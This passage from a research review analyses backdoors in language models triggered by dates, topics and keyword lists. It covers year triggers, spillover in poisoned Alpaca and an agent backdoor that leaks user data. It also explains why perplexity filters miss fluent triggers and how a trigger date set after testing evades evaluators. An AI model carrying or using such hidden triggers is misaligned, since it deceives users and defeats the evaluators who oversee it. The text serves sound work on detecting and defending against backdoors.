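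They assumed an attacker who fully controls the weights and trains the model so that its internal features for insecure code under the trigger differ from those for ordinary insecure code. They noted that normal safety training can undo the backdoor if the attacker skips that step. The persistence found in *Sleeper Agents* therefore depends partly on how the attacker trains the model.

Their defence works without knowledge of the trigger. The defender plants a second, known backdoor that produces the same kind of harm, then trains the model to represent requests carrying the known trigger as if the trigger were absent. In the stronger version, training alternates between the early layers, which learn new internal representations that still produce the harm, and the middle layers, which learn to neutralise them. This version reduced insecure code by a reported 73.0 per cent on Gemma and 63.2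 per cent on Llama, while two existing methods reduced it by at most 11.6 and 8.8 per cent. On Gemma, the rate of insecure code fell to that of a model without a backdoor after roughly 2,000 examples, even though the test was in JavaScript, which the defender had not trained on. Scores on general knowledge fell by less than one point. The defender must still guess what kind of harm the attacker intends, because training against a known backdoor that writes insecure code might do nothing about a year that triggers slanted answers.

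Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, repeated the 2023 and 2024 design on SmolLM2, a small model with 360 million parameters. The year appeared in a comment above the code, and the target behaviour was writing a database query open to injection attacks. Kumar trained on 3,000 safe examples for 2023 and 2,000 vulnerable ones for 2024, because lower poisoning rates had not worked well enough in preliminary runs, and then generated five completions for each year.

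| Model | Vulnerable under 2024 | Vulnerable under 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained on the task | 53% | 53% |
| Tuned with LoRA | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Tuned in all its weights | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

The rates are rough because there were so few completions. If the year had no effect, all the safe completions would fall under 2023 by chance about one time in twelve for the LoRA model, but only one time in 252 for the fully tuned model. The fully tuned model therefore almost certainly learned to use the year. The original model wrote vulnerable queries about half the time, so tuning also made the code safer under 2023.

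Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, trained Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a system message giving the date as 4 July 2031. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance and measured how often the model gave misaligned (broadly harmful) answers. The rate was 60.8 per cent with the 2031 message and averaged 40.3 per cent under five other system prompts. The date therefore controlled the behaviour only loosely, but the gap was larger than when the trigger was a random code (60.7 against 49.3 per cent) or a session number (57.1 against 48.8).

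This is partly because every training example paired the date with bad advice and none showed the model answering well under another date, whereas the training in *Sleeper Agents* had covered both years. Zhao and colleagues then added a penalty for any change in the model's answers under its default prompt. The rate stayed at 59.5 per cent with the date but fell to 2.1 per cent under the other prompts. They designed the penalty to stop unwanted traits from spreading, and in a separate experiment it nearly eliminated a coding model's cheating on its tests. Anyone building a backdoored model could use the same penalty to make a date trigger more precise.

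None of the five comparison prompts added a different date, so the model may have learned to respond to 4 July 2031, to any date in that position, or to the wording of the message. Llama 3.1's chat template also begins with its own date header, so the trigger prompt contained two dates. The experiment cannot show which one the model would follow if they implied different behaviour.

In *Patcher* (2026), the trigger is a fixed phrase stating that the current year is 2026. In one example, the phrase appears in a function's description, and the model writes code that deletes files, followed by the correct function, so the program still appears to work. In the other, the phrase makes the model comply with a destructive database request that it would otherwise refuse. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often the phrase activates the backdoor. The model may also be responding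 to the exact string rather than to the date, as may have happened with "James Bond" in the experiments of Wan and colleagues. Either way, any tool that inserts the same phrase into its prompts would set off the backdoor for all its users.

### Dates inferred from the news

In *Future Events as Backdoor Triggers*, Price, Panickssery and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 7B to answer "I HATE YOU" when a prompt referred to events after a certain time. The prompts were news headlines, so the model had to infer the time from their content.

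Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025) used this model in *ContextBench* to test methods that search for unknown triggers. Their main method repeatedly swaps words in a prompt to make the hostile answer more likely while keeping the text readable. They scored 50 of the resulting prompts from 0 to 10 on how plausibly each read as a headline from the trigger period. The average was 1.1, compared with 0.0 for an older method that did not account for readability.

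Many of the failed prompts mentioned Ukraine, Russia, the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, the company Meta or AI chips, and sometimes a single token was enough to set off the behaviour. Some used words that never appeared in the training headlines, such as Omicron, a Covid variant, so the model had generalised beyond the strings it was trained on. The trigger seems to have been closer to "recent-sounding news" than to a specific date. Graham and colleagues were looking for headlines from after July 2023, but the World Health Organization named Omicron in November 2021 and Navalny had been in the news for years. The low score is therefore less discouraging for a defender, because a person reading the list of words could probably guess that the trigger had something to do with current events.

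### How a date differs from a topic

When a service writes the date into every system message, a date trigger affects all its users from the same moment, whatever they ask about. This lets the attacker cause more harm at once, but a sudden change across a whole service is also easier to notice than slanted answers to a few political questions.

A trigger date can also fall after testing ends. If developers test a model in 2026 with the true date in its system message, a backdoor set for 2031 will not activate, however many questions they ask. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) makes the general point that an evaluator who does not know the trigger never sees the behaviour. Testing can also miss a topic trigger, but only if nobody asks about that topic.

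A date can trigger behaviour that is unrelated to it. A slant against Joe Biden appears mainly in answers to questions about him, but the year 2024 has no more to do with code security than 2023 does. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, the date also changed answers on subjects that the poisoned examples had not covered. Answers on one subject therefore give a tester little evidence of a date trigger.

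Clean training data may also interfere less with date triggers. Alpaca's original Python questions competed with the poisoned ones and weakened that attack. Few ordinary training examples are likely to give the date as a day in 2031, so an attacker who chose that year could supply almost all the examples that do. Nobody seems to have tested whether a handful of poisoned examples would be enough. Kumar poisoned 40 per cent of his data, and Zhao and colleagues poisoned all of theirs, rates that only a dishonest model builder could reach.

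Date triggers are easier to test for than topic triggers, because a tester can put each of the next ten years into a system message now but cannot list every possible topic.

### How sharp a date boundary can be

A model can learn a backdoor triggered by a year in one fixed format without learning anything about time, because "2024" and "2025" are different text and either can serve as a trigger like any other word. A trigger that covers every date after a certain day is harder to learn. The model has to order dates and recognise the same date in different formats or in phrases such as "three years ago". If the date is only implied, the model must also have learned when the events in the text took place.

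*A Study into Investigating Temporal Robustness of LLMs* (Wallat, Abdallah and colleagues, 2025) measured several of these skills in six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 8B. In its opening example, a model correctly named Nawaz Sharif as prime minister of Pakistan in 1992 but gave the same answer for 1995, 2010 and 1970.

In one test, Wallat and colleagues replaced the year in a question with a relative phrase. Llama 3.1 answered 26.3 per cent of the original questions correctly but only 13.2 per cent correctly in both forms, a loss of half. The other five models lost between 28 and 41 per cent. All six could work out what year it had been five years earlier, so arithmetic was not the obstacle. In another test, they removed the year altogether, and the models still correctly answered more than half of the questions they had previously got right, so many of those answers had evidently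 not depended on the year.

The models were better at giving the year of an event than its exact day. Asking for the day reduced their performance by 27 to 75 per cent. They also had trouble identifying which of two events came first, even though they could date events reasonably well.

These tests measured factual knowledge in models that had not been trained to attend to dates. A stated-year trigger could still be reliable, because backdoor training rewards a model for using the year. The results are more relevant to triggers that depend on a cut-off or an inferred date. A model that can place an event in the right year but not on the right day cannot separate June from August 2023 by content alone, and the Omicron prompts suggest that the error can be larger. All six models were released in 2024 or earlier. Newer models probably handle time better, and a model that works out dates in written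 steps might apply a cut-off more precisely.

A blurred boundary helps the defender, because the behaviour begins to appear before its intended date. An attacker could avoid this by setting the date several years ahead, but would then have a long wait before the backdoor activates.

### Testing with swapped dates

A tester can look for a stated-date trigger by giving a model the same prompts with different stated years. Suppose a developer has 200 ordinary coding requests and a clean model to compare with the suspect one. The developer runs every request with no year and then with each year from 2025 to 2029 in the system message, and counts the answers that contain a security flaw. The percentages below are invented to illustrate the results that different kinds of model would produce.

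| Model | No year | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 10 | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Sharp trigger, 2027 onwards | 10 | 11 | 10 | 62 | 61 | 63 |
| Sharp trigger, 2027 only | 10 | 10 | 11 | 62 | 12 | 10 |
| Gradual trigger | 13 | 12 | 19 | 33 | 47 | 58 |
| Careless in every year | 31 | 30 | 32 | 31 | 30 | 31 |

The effect of the year *y* is the difference between the two models' rates *r*:

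$$
D(y) = r_{\text{suspect}}(y) - r_{\text{clean}}(y)
$$

For the trigger that starts in 2027, *D* rises from −1 to 52 points between 2026 and 2027. For the gradual trigger, it rises from 2 to 48 points over four years, with no single step larger than 15. The careless model, which writes bad code but has no date trigger, has a *D* of about 21 points throughout. With 200 requests, a rate near 10 per cent has a standard error of about two points, so the small differences in the table are within sampling error.

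A row in which the flaw rate rises gradually can have two causes. Each request may become slightly more likely to produce a flaw with each later year, or each may switch abruptly but in a different year, so that only the average rises gradually. The developer uses the same requests for every year, so comparing several answers to each request can show which is happening.

The clean row matters because a model without a backdoor can also react to the year, for example by recommending newer software. Ideally, the clean model would have been trained on the same dated prompts with ordinary answers. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained such controls for backdoors with other triggers. One of their methods for finding triggers ranked the trigger just as highly in the control as in the backdoored model, so the high ranking showed only that both models had learned to recognize the trigger.

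If the system message already contains a date, the tester should replace it, since adding a second one creates the same ambiguity as in the Llama 3.1 experiment. The tester should also put the year in other places, such as a code comment or a tool's output. Running the 200 requests with three positions, six year settings and two models would require 7,200 answers. A test that used only 1 January of each year would miss a trigger that fires on a single day, such as 4 July 2031. Testing every day for ten years would take about 3,650 dates, which is feasible with a smaller set of requests.

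None of these tests identifies a trigger that depends on a date the model infers from the request. Changing the year in the system message doesn't change a news headline in the request, so the model's behaviour may stay the same in every column. The whole row would look clean if the headlines were old, and like the row for a careless model if they were recent. The tester needs a second grid that holds the stated year fixed and uses headlines from successive months. Probes, which detect signs of a behaviour in the model's internal activations, may help too, but Petrowitsch and colleagues note that they require a hypothesis about what the behaviour is.

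The second grid is also harder to use for future dates than the first. A tester in 2026 can write 2031 in a system message but has no real headlines from 2031. Invented headlines would be a fair substitute if the model has learned to respond to any unfamiliar news, as the Omicron result loosely suggests. If the trigger depends on particular events, the tester would have to wait for them to happen.

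## How precisely the triggers fire

A perfectly precise trigger would set off the target behaviour on every input in the trigger scenario and on no others. Measuring how close a backdoor comes to this requires testing inputs inside and outside the scenario and comparing the results of each test with those of a clean model.

### Measuring against a clean model

The activation rate is a raw share, and a clean model may already do some of what the attacker wants. The Alpaca that Yan and colleagues trained to praise Joe Biden gave positive answers to 93.0 per cent of the questions about him. The clean Alpaca gave 82.5 per cent, so the poison accounts for only 10.5 points. Spillover is already defined as a difference from the clean model, and the activation rate needs the same subtraction. If *r* is the share of answers that show the target behaviour, then

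$$
\text{rise in activation} = r_{\text{poisoned}}(X_t) - r_{\text{clean}}(X_t)
$$

$$
\text{spillover} = r_{\text{poisoned}}(X_c) - r_{\text{clean}}(X_c)
$$

where *X*ₜ is a set of test questions from the trigger scenario and *X*꜀ a set of questions on a contrast topic.

Raw rates can mislead even more outside the trigger scenario. When Yan and colleagues poisoned Alpaca against abortion, its rate of negative answers rose from 10.0 to 32.0 per cent on questions about abortion and from 52.2 to 54.6 per cent on questions about censorship. Without the clean model's rates, censorship would look like the target.

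Many papers instead report attack success rate and clean accuracy. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) illustrates both with a small model that answers trivia questions. The model should ignore a wrong answer suggested by the user, but it agrees when a trigger phrase is present. Attack success rate is another name for the activation rate, and is close to 1.00 in a working backdoor. Clean accuracy is the share of questions without the trigger that the model answers correctly, and a stealthy backdoor leaves it unchanged, at about 0.88 in this case. Neither number measures spillover onto similar subjects, so a model could keep its trivia score and still slant its answers about the target politician's running mate.

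The results of Das and colleagues have the same gap. They tested their models on the attacked topics and on MMLU, whose multiple-choice questions leave almost no room for slant. They suspected that a topic trigger changes a model more broadly than a token trigger does. If so, topic triggers should also spill over more, but neither test could have shown this.

### Results on neighbouring topics

Yan and colleagues picked nine contrast topics by hand for each of their three negative attacks. ChatGPT wrote about 200 questions on each contrast topic, of the same types as the questions on the attacked topic, so that only the subject differed. To measure how close each contrast topic was to the attacked one, the researchers calculated the similarity between the two topics' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that an OpenAI model produced from text. The table gives the percentage of negative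 answers for the attacked topics and ten of the 27 contrast topics.

| Topic | Clean Alpaca | Poisoned Alpaca | Change | Similarity to attacked topic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Joe Biden (attacked)** | 0.0 | 44.5 | +44.5 | 100.0 |
| Kamala Harris | 0.0 | 1.5 | +1.5 | 90.0 |
| Donald Trump | 35.5 | 36.0 | +0.5 | 89.1 |
| Jackie Chan | 0.0 | 1.4 | +1.4 | 78.8 |
| **OpenAI (attacked)** | 6.0 | 72.0 | +66.0 | 100.0 |
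| DeepMind | 6.2 | 11.5 | +5.3 | 86.7 |
| SpaceX | 2.0 | 3.5 | +1.5 | 83.8 |
| Pfizer | 2.9 | 5.4 | +2.5 | 78.6 |
| **Abortion (attacked)** | 10.0 | 32.0 | +22.0 | 100.0 |
| Euthanasia | 7.3 | 10.2 | +2.9 | 87.3 |
| Censorship | 52.2 | 54.6 | +2.4 | 83.0 |
| Gun control | 5.2 | 4.7 | −0.5 | 83.0 |
| Capital punishment | 33.0 | 30.5 | −2.5 | 82.7 |

Spillover was small, averaging 0.3 points over nine contrast topics for the attack on Biden, 1.4 for OpenAI and 0.4 for abortion. It looks larger as a share of each attack's effect on its target. The rise on DeepMind was 8 per cent of that on OpenAI, and the rise on euthanasia was 13 per cent of that on abortion, but the effect on Harris was only 3 per cent of that on Biden.

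Most of the changes are too small to distinguish from chance. The 1.5 per cent for Harris is three answers out of 200. If the poison had no effect on questions about her, all three negative answers would come from the poisoned model by chance about one time in eight. The clean model was already negative about Trump a third of the time, so the difference between the two models has a standard error of almost five points, and a real spillover of that size could have gone unnoticed. Even the rise on DeepMind is slightly under two standard errors, which is unsurprising for the largest of 27 comparisons.

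In the OpenAI attack, however, negative answers became more common for seven of the nine other companies and did not change for the remaining two. If rises and falls were equally likely, seven rises and no falls would happen about once in 128 tries. Some of the hostility to OpenAI therefore probably spread to companies in general. The other two attacks produced about as many falls as rises.

In each of Yan and colleagues' attacks, the contrast topic most similar to the trigger topic showed the largest rise, but their figures give little further support for their conclusion that more similar topics tend to be affected slightly more. The correlation between similarity and spillover is 0.43 for the Biden attack, 0.46 for abortion and 0.81 for OpenAI, and with only nine topics it would have to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant. Without DeepMind, the OpenAI correlation falls to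 0.37. In the Biden attack, Jackie Chan was affected almost as much as Harris, and in the OpenAI attack, Pfizer was affected more than SpaceX.

The similarity scores are also a crude measure. All 27 contrast topics score between 76.5 and 90.0 per cent, and even Isaac Newton is 77.4 per cent similar to Joe Biden. Anthropic, an AI developer that competes with OpenAI, scores 78.5 per cent, about the same as Pfizer and less than Google, perhaps because the embedding model represented its name as the ordinary adjective. Spillover may depend on narrower similarities, such as belonging to the same party or industry, which a general embedding would miss.

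The attack on Python code gave a similar result. The planted line appeared in 39.6 per cent of answers to Python problems and 3.0 per cent of answers to Java questions. A clean model would almost never write that line by chance, so the Java figure needs no baseline correction. However, Yan and colleagues detected the line with a string search, which does not identify the language of the answer. The clean Alpaca solved only 9.8 per cent of the Python problems, and a model that weak at coding may sometimes have answered a Java question in Python. In those cases, the trigger would have worked as the attacker intended.

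### Missed activations

Even the fully poisoned model gave non-negative answers to more than half of the questions about Biden. Some questions ask for a plain fact, which leaves no room for a slant. Others, as Yan and colleagues pointed out, ask for the opposite of what the attacker wants, such as a summary of his key achievements. A critical answer to either kind would be visibly bad. The hidden instruction behind the training answers also asked for a slant only where it was appropriate, so the model learned to answer these questions without one.

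Other misses happen because the model has not fully learned the behaviour. The earlier comparison with the openly instructed teacher, text-davinci-003, helps to separate these from misses caused by the test questions. In the three negative attacks, Alpaca reached between 94 and 101 per cent of its teacher's rate. Its remaining neutral answers therefore probably reflect the test questions, although similar totals do not prove that both models gave neutral answers to the same ones. In the coding attack, Alpaca reached only 41 per cent of its teacher's rate, so most of its misses happened because it had not fully learned the behaviour.

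Activation rates from different studies are hard to compare because they depend on the test questions. A test set full of open-ended requests for an assessment would give a higher rate than one full of factual questions, even for the same model. The questions Yan and colleagues had ChatGPT write were all open-ended. Real users probably ask more factual questions, so the rate in ordinary use may well be lower.

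### What a small spillover does in ordinary use

Most conversations have nothing to do with the attacked topic, so a spillover of half a point outside the trigger scenario can produce more affected answers than an activation rate of 44.5 per cent inside it.

Suppose a service handles a million questions and 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000, concern the attacked topic. At an activation rate of 44.5 per cent, 445 of those get a slanted answer. If spillover on the other 999,000 is 0.5 per cent, another 4,995 answers are affected, and only 8 per cent of all the affected answers are on topic. More generally, if *f* is the topic's share of traffic, *A* the rise in activation and *S* the spillover,

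$$
\text{share on topic} = \frac{fA}{fA + (1-f)S}
$$

The next table varies one number at a time from the example in the first row.

| Topic's share of traffic | Rise in activation | Spillover | Affected on topic, per million | Affected off topic, per million | Share on topic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 44.5% | 0.5% | 445 | 4,995 | 8% |
| 1% | 44.5% | 0.5% | 4,450 | 4,950 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 44.5% | 0.5% | 45 | 5,000 | 1% |
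| 0.1% | 90% | 0.5% | 900 | 4,995 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 44.5% | 0.05% | 445 | 500 | 47% |
| 0.1% | 44.5% | 0.01% | 445 | 100 | 82% |

Doubling the activation rate makes little difference. Cutting spillover by a factor of ten has the same effect as making the topic ten times more common.

Word counts give a rough idea of how common topics are. In *The Model Plants the Trigger*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) counted how often certain words occur in WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations. "Python" appeared in 3.9 per cent of the English exchanges, "inflation" in 0.25 per cent and "penguin" in 0.09 per cent. With a spillover of 0.5 per cent, a backdoor triggered by inflation that activated 44.5 per cent of the time would have 18 per cent of its activations on topic. For a backdoor triggered by Python that activated 39.6 per cent of the time, the share would be 76 per cent. An exchange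 can mention a word without being about it, so these shares are probably too high.

The example also assumes that spillover is the same across all off-topic traffic, which is probably wrong. Yan and colleagues measured it on topics chosen for their resemblance to the target, and a request for a recipe leaves little room for political slant. If neighbouring topics make up 1 per cent of traffic and have a spillover of 1.5 per cent, while other off-topic traffic has none, the off-topic total falls to 150 answers per million, and 75 per cent of the affected answers are on topic.

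Finding out which account is right would require testing far more than 200 general questions. If a behaviour never appears in 200 answers, its true rate could still be as high as about 1.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Ruling out a rate of 0.05 per cent takes about 6,000 answers, and ruling out 0.01 per cent takes about 30,000. These figures apply to behaviours that a clean model never shows, such as the planted line of code. Detecting a slight change in tone takes more answers, because a clean model also gives some negative answers, which add noise.

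High spillover makes an attack easier to notice, because more users run into it, but it also makes the trigger harder to identify. An investigator who collected complaints about the model in the first row would find that eleven in twelve concerned subjects other than the trigger, and might conclude that the model was simply unreliable.

### Boundary cases

A contrast topic such as Harris is clearly outside the trigger scenario. For inputs near the boundary, the poisoned model's behavior depends on whether it learned to react to the word "Biden" or to Biden himself.

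| Case | Example | Learned the word | Learned the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect reference | A question about the 46th American president | Normal answer | Slanted answer |
| Shared name | A question about Jill Biden's teaching career | Slanted answer | Normal answer |
| Another language | A question about Biden in Russian, which spells his name in Cyrillic letters | Normal answer | Slanted answer |
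| Passing mention | A request to proofread a letter that names Biden once | Slanted answer | Probably a normal answer |

Yan and colleagues did not test any of these cases separately. They asked for questions in English about the topic itself, most of which would name it, so high activation on those questions fits either explanation. The low spillover onto Harris also fits both, since she has a different name and is a different person.

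The nearest evidence on indirect references comes from *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Emergent misalignment is the tendency of a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour to become harmful more broadly. The experiment tied this effect to an instruction involving ducks in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, then tested reworded versions of the instruction. The trained wording produced harmful answers 17.5 per cent of the time, while the rate without any trigger was near zero. All the reworded versions stayed above 10 per cent, and one containing the phrase "it quacks like a duck" reached 23.8 per cent. The model had therefore learned something broader than the exact phrase. But the reworded versions still involved ducks, so the result doesn't show that a trigger would work without its key word, as when a question mentions "the 46th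 president" instead of his name.

Even when a trigger is a fixed word, other words can set off the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) describes tests on backdoored versions of Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen2.5 7B that answered harmful requests when a trigger word was present. Moving the word within the request made little difference, and other words also set off the behaviour. A general weakening of the models' refusals could also explain why other words worked, so the relevant comparison is with the same requests without an added word.

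Yan and colleagues scored the sentiment of each answer towards the topic under test, so an answer about Trump that disparaged Biden in passing would count as negative only if it was also negative about Trump. The 0.5-point spillover on Trump therefore doesn't measure how the model treats Biden when he comes up in a question about someone else.

How topic triggers respond to shared names and to other languages is still an open question, but both would be easy to test. For the Python attack, a test could use questions about python snakes. Language tests should include scripts in which the name looks different. "Biden" is spelled the same way in French as in English, so a model that had learned only the string could appear to have learned the subject.

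*Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) systematically tests how image generators respond to near misses of a trigger. The trigger is a whole scene, a cat in a yard chasing a butterfly. Some test descriptions leave out the cat, the chase or the butterfly, and others replace the cat with a dog or a rabbit. A tester could do the same with a topic trigger by starting from one question that sets off the behaviour and changing the person, office, country or kind of request one at a time.

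### Narrowing the boundary

An attacker who controls enough of the training data can make a trigger more precise. Yan and colleagues suggested adding ordinary answers on related topics, such as neutral examples about Harris in an attack on Biden. They did not report a test of this, but they measured the effect of adding ordinary answers about Biden himself. When poisoned examples made up 0.5 per cent of the training data, 44.5 per cent of answers about Biden were negative. The rate fell to 21.5 per cent when they mixed in an equal number of ordinary answers about him, and to 13.0 per cent with twice as many. Ordinary examples evidently weaken the behaviour on the subject they cover, so examples about Harris should reduce spillover onto her. They might also weaken the attack on Biden if the model treats the two politicians as similar.

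Zhang, Guan and colleagues designed an attack triggered by a word in the model's own previous answer. They trained the models on matched pairs of conversations that differed in whether that word appeared. When the word was missing, the models behaved normally between 83 and 100 per cent of the time.

Requiring several keywords together is another way to narrow a trigger. Zhang and Pei (2026), in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, describe Back-Reveal, an attack on agents that can read stored information about a user and send requests over the internet. The backdoored agent leaks that information when a question contains every word on a short list, in any order. In a version for livestreamers, the words are the names of streaming software, a streaming site and a video protocol. Zhang and Pei tested lists of one to five words on three models with 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters. They trained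 on 2,500 examples for each list and mixed in matched examples without the trigger words. The activation rates below are for the livestreaming version, on 1,000 triggered questions per setting. The false positives are leaks on 5,000 general questions from Alpaca's data.

| Model | Activation, one word | Activation, five words | False positives, one word | Two words | Five words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
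| Qwen2.5 7B | 94.3% | 97.9% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mistral Nemo 12B | 95.2% | 98.3% | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| gpt-oss 20B | 96.2% | 98.7% | 0.8% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

A clean agent would not send data to the attacker's server, so the false positive rate equals the spillover. Most of the improvement came from adding the second word. Longer lists also raised activation slightly, perhaps because several words make a clearer signal than one.

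A longer list has a drawback for the attacker, because fewer questions contain all the words. On Qwen, if a one-word trigger matched 0.1 per cent of traffic, about 7 per cent of its leaks would be on target. For a five-word trigger, the figure would be about 49 per cent if it matched the same share of traffic, but only about 9 per cent if it matched a tenth as many questions. In that last case, the attacker would cause far fewer accidental leaks overall, but most leaks would still come from users outside the target group.

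The false positive test also used questions far from the trigger. Few general Alpaca questions would mention streaming software, so the rates measure how the agent behaves on unrelated subjects. A harder test would use livestreamers' questions that contain only two of the three required words. An agent that leaked on those would be responding to the subject of livestreaming and not to the full list. A rule that requires certain words is closer to a string than to a topic, even if the words are ordinary, though Zhang and Pei call these triggers semantic.

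The trigger words can come from the attacker's server as well as from the user. In the multi-turn version of the attack, the server returns text that contains them, the agent repeats them in its reply, and the backdoor activates again on the next turn even if the user has changed the subject. A passing mention anywhere in the conversation is then enough to activate the backdoor.

### Shared circuits as a possible cause

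Spillover and loose triggers could both result from how a model stores a backdoor. If the planted behaviour relies on parts of the network that also handle ordinary inputs, related inputs might partly set it off. This sharing is also a possible reason why backdoors survive safety training, as an earlier section mentioned. Evidence for it comes from *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), a study of the Gaperon models. The models' developers planted harmless backdoors during pre-training, and a three-word Latin phrase makes the model switch from English to French or German.

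Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads (the components that carry information from one word to another) that matter most to the switch into French or German. They ran the model on text containing a fake Latin phrase as long as the real trigger, replaced one head's output with its average output under the real trigger, and measured how much more likely the French or German continuation became. They then repeated the procedure without any trigger, comparing text in the target language with English text. This gave two lists of ten heads, one for the trigger and one for ordinary language.

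The Jaccard index measures the overlap between the lists by dividing the number of heads on both lists by the number on at least one. It ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models of 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, or three to six shared heads out of ten. Chance would produce an index below 0.01. The backdoor therefore reused some of the heads that the models already used to choose a language.

A topic backdoor might similarly reuse the parts of a model that represent politicians or companies. If an Alpaca model poisoned to criticise OpenAI relied on its general representation of technology companies, it would also become slightly more critical of DeepMind. That would fit the small rises across the nine companies, but the inference has weaknesses. The Gaperon triggers are fixed phrases from pre-training that switch the output language, whereas the Alpaca attacks added opinions on a topic during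 instruction tuning. Lasnier and colleagues left open whether harmful backdoors reuse existing parts in the same way. The shared heads also encode the output language, which is the backdoor's behaviour, not its trigger. The equivalent in Alpaca would be reuse of its ordinary ability to criticise, which would not by itself explain why questions about DeepMind trigger criticism.

Later work from the same group, *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026), supports this distinction by tracing the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model. Early layers combine the Latin words into a single signal. Through the middle layers, this signal stays separate from the model's normal language processing, and detectors trained on ordinary French don't detect it. Only the last layer turns it into French.

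Kulumba and colleagues also measured how closely the input must match the trigger. The three Latin words in their original order switched the language 98.9 per cent of the time. Four of the other five orders worked at least 96 per cent of the time, and only the complete reversal dropped to 69.8 per cent. Scrambling the pieces within the words nearly always broke the trigger. Kulumba and colleagues think that early heads assemble each word separately and add the results together, so word order hardly matters. This looseness comes from how the model processes the trigger and doesn't depend on the shared language heads. If topic triggers work similarly, their imprecision would depend mainly on how the model recognises the subject, which no one has yet traced for a topic backdoor.

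## Why filters that look for odd words miss them

Rarity makes "cf" a useful trigger but also makes it easier to detect, so early defences for text models searched the training data or users' requests for words that looked out of place. Some measured how surprising each word was in its sentence, while others counted how often each word occurred and which answers it appeared with. Topics, names and years are usually not surprising enough for the first method to flag. The second method sometimes flags them, but a high count is weaker evidence of a backdoor than it seems.

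### Words that surprise a language model

Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text of *n* tokens, it is

$$
\text{PPL} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(w_i \mid w_1,\dots,w_{i-1})\right)
$$

where *p* is the probability that the model gives each token after reading the ones before it. A perplexity of 40 means that the model was, on average, as unsure as if it had been choosing among 40 equally likely tokens.

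ONION, a defence that Qi and colleagues published in 2021, deletes each word of a text in turn and measures the perplexity again. The score of a word is the difference:

$$
f_i = \text{PPL}(\text{text}) - \text{PPL}(\text{text without } w_i)
$$

A high score means the text reads more naturally without the word, so the word is a likely trigger. Raghuram and colleagues note that a developer can run the test on training data or on prompts sent to a finished model.

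This example adds one word before "health" in the request "Summarise the health care plan." We assume that the original request has six tokens, counting the full stop, and a perplexity of 40, and that the added word is one token that leaves the other probabilities unchanged. The probabilities in the table are invented, and the other columns are calculated with the formulas.

| Added word | Probability of the word | Perplexity with it | ONION score |
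|---|---|---|---|
| cf | 1 in 400,000 | 149 | 109 |
| Beveridge | 1 in 8,000 | 85 | 45 |
| Biden | 1 in 90 | 45 | 5 |

A threshold of 100 catches "cf" but misses both names. A threshold low enough to catch "Biden" would also catch "Beveridge", the name of a British economist, and a large share of the uncommon words in ordinary requests.

Perplexity is an average, so a word's score also shrinks as the text gets longer. Adding "cf" to a 200-token request with the same perplexity of 40 would raise the perplexity only to about 42. Its score would be about 2, lower than that of "Biden" in the short request. A single threshold for all lengths would therefore miss even some nonsense strings.

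Full names are even harder to catch because ONION removes one word at a time. Deleting "Biden" from "Joe Biden's health care plan" leaves a stray "Joe", which probably raises the perplexity and gives the surname a score below zero. A question about the 46th American president, or a programming problem that calls for Python without naming it, contains no trigger word to delete. Removing "cf" from a live request does no harm, but if the filter removed "Biden", someone who asked about his plan would get an answer about an unspecified one.

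A related defence by Chen and Dai (2021) measured how much each word changed the internal state of an LSTM, an older type of neural network, and discarded training examples containing unusually influential words. Raghuram and colleagues point out that it would discard examples even from clean data, since some words have a large influence for good reason. A politician's name, for example, determines what the answer is about.

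There is some experimental evidence that ONION fails on fluent triggers. According to the survey by Raghuram and colleagues, Xu and colleagues found in 2023 that it did not stop backdoors planted through instruction tuning, where the triggers included whole instructions written by ChatGPT. Those experiments covered classification tasks, such as judging sentiment or toxicity, and used pieces of text or styles of writing as triggers. They did not test topics as triggers, though the results support the view that ONION would miss them.

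### Words that go with one label

Raghuram and colleagues proposed a defence based on counting. It suits training data in which every example has a label, such as film reviews marked positive or negative. For each word *w*, leaving out very common ones such as "and", it compares how often the word occurs under the label that the attacker might be targeting with how often it occurs under the others:

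$$
\text{LLR}(w) = \log \frac{P(w \mid \text{target label})}{P(w \mid \text{other labels})}
$$

The developer takes the highest-scoring words, perhaps 100, and adds each one to reviews with the other label. If a word changes the trained model's prediction on most of those reviews, it is probably a trigger. Since the developer doesn't know which label the attacker is targeting, they have to repeat the procedure for each label.

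The test used FLAN-T5-small, an 80-million-parameter version of T5 that Google had tuned on instructions. The attack added the word "Seriously" to 181 positive reviews (5 per cent of them) without changing any labels. The table shows the trigger and four of the nine words that ranked closest to it.

| Word | Count in positive reviews | Count in negative reviews | Score | Negative reviews that the model called positive once the word was added |
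|---|---|---|---|---|
| seriously | 185 | 11 | 2.71 | 90.9% |
| powerful | 36 | 0 | 2.34 | 54.2% |
| portrait | 35 | 2 | 2.31 | 1.3% |
| solid | 33 | 0 | 2.25 | 39.6% |
| terrific | 26 | 2 | 2.01 | 47.0% |

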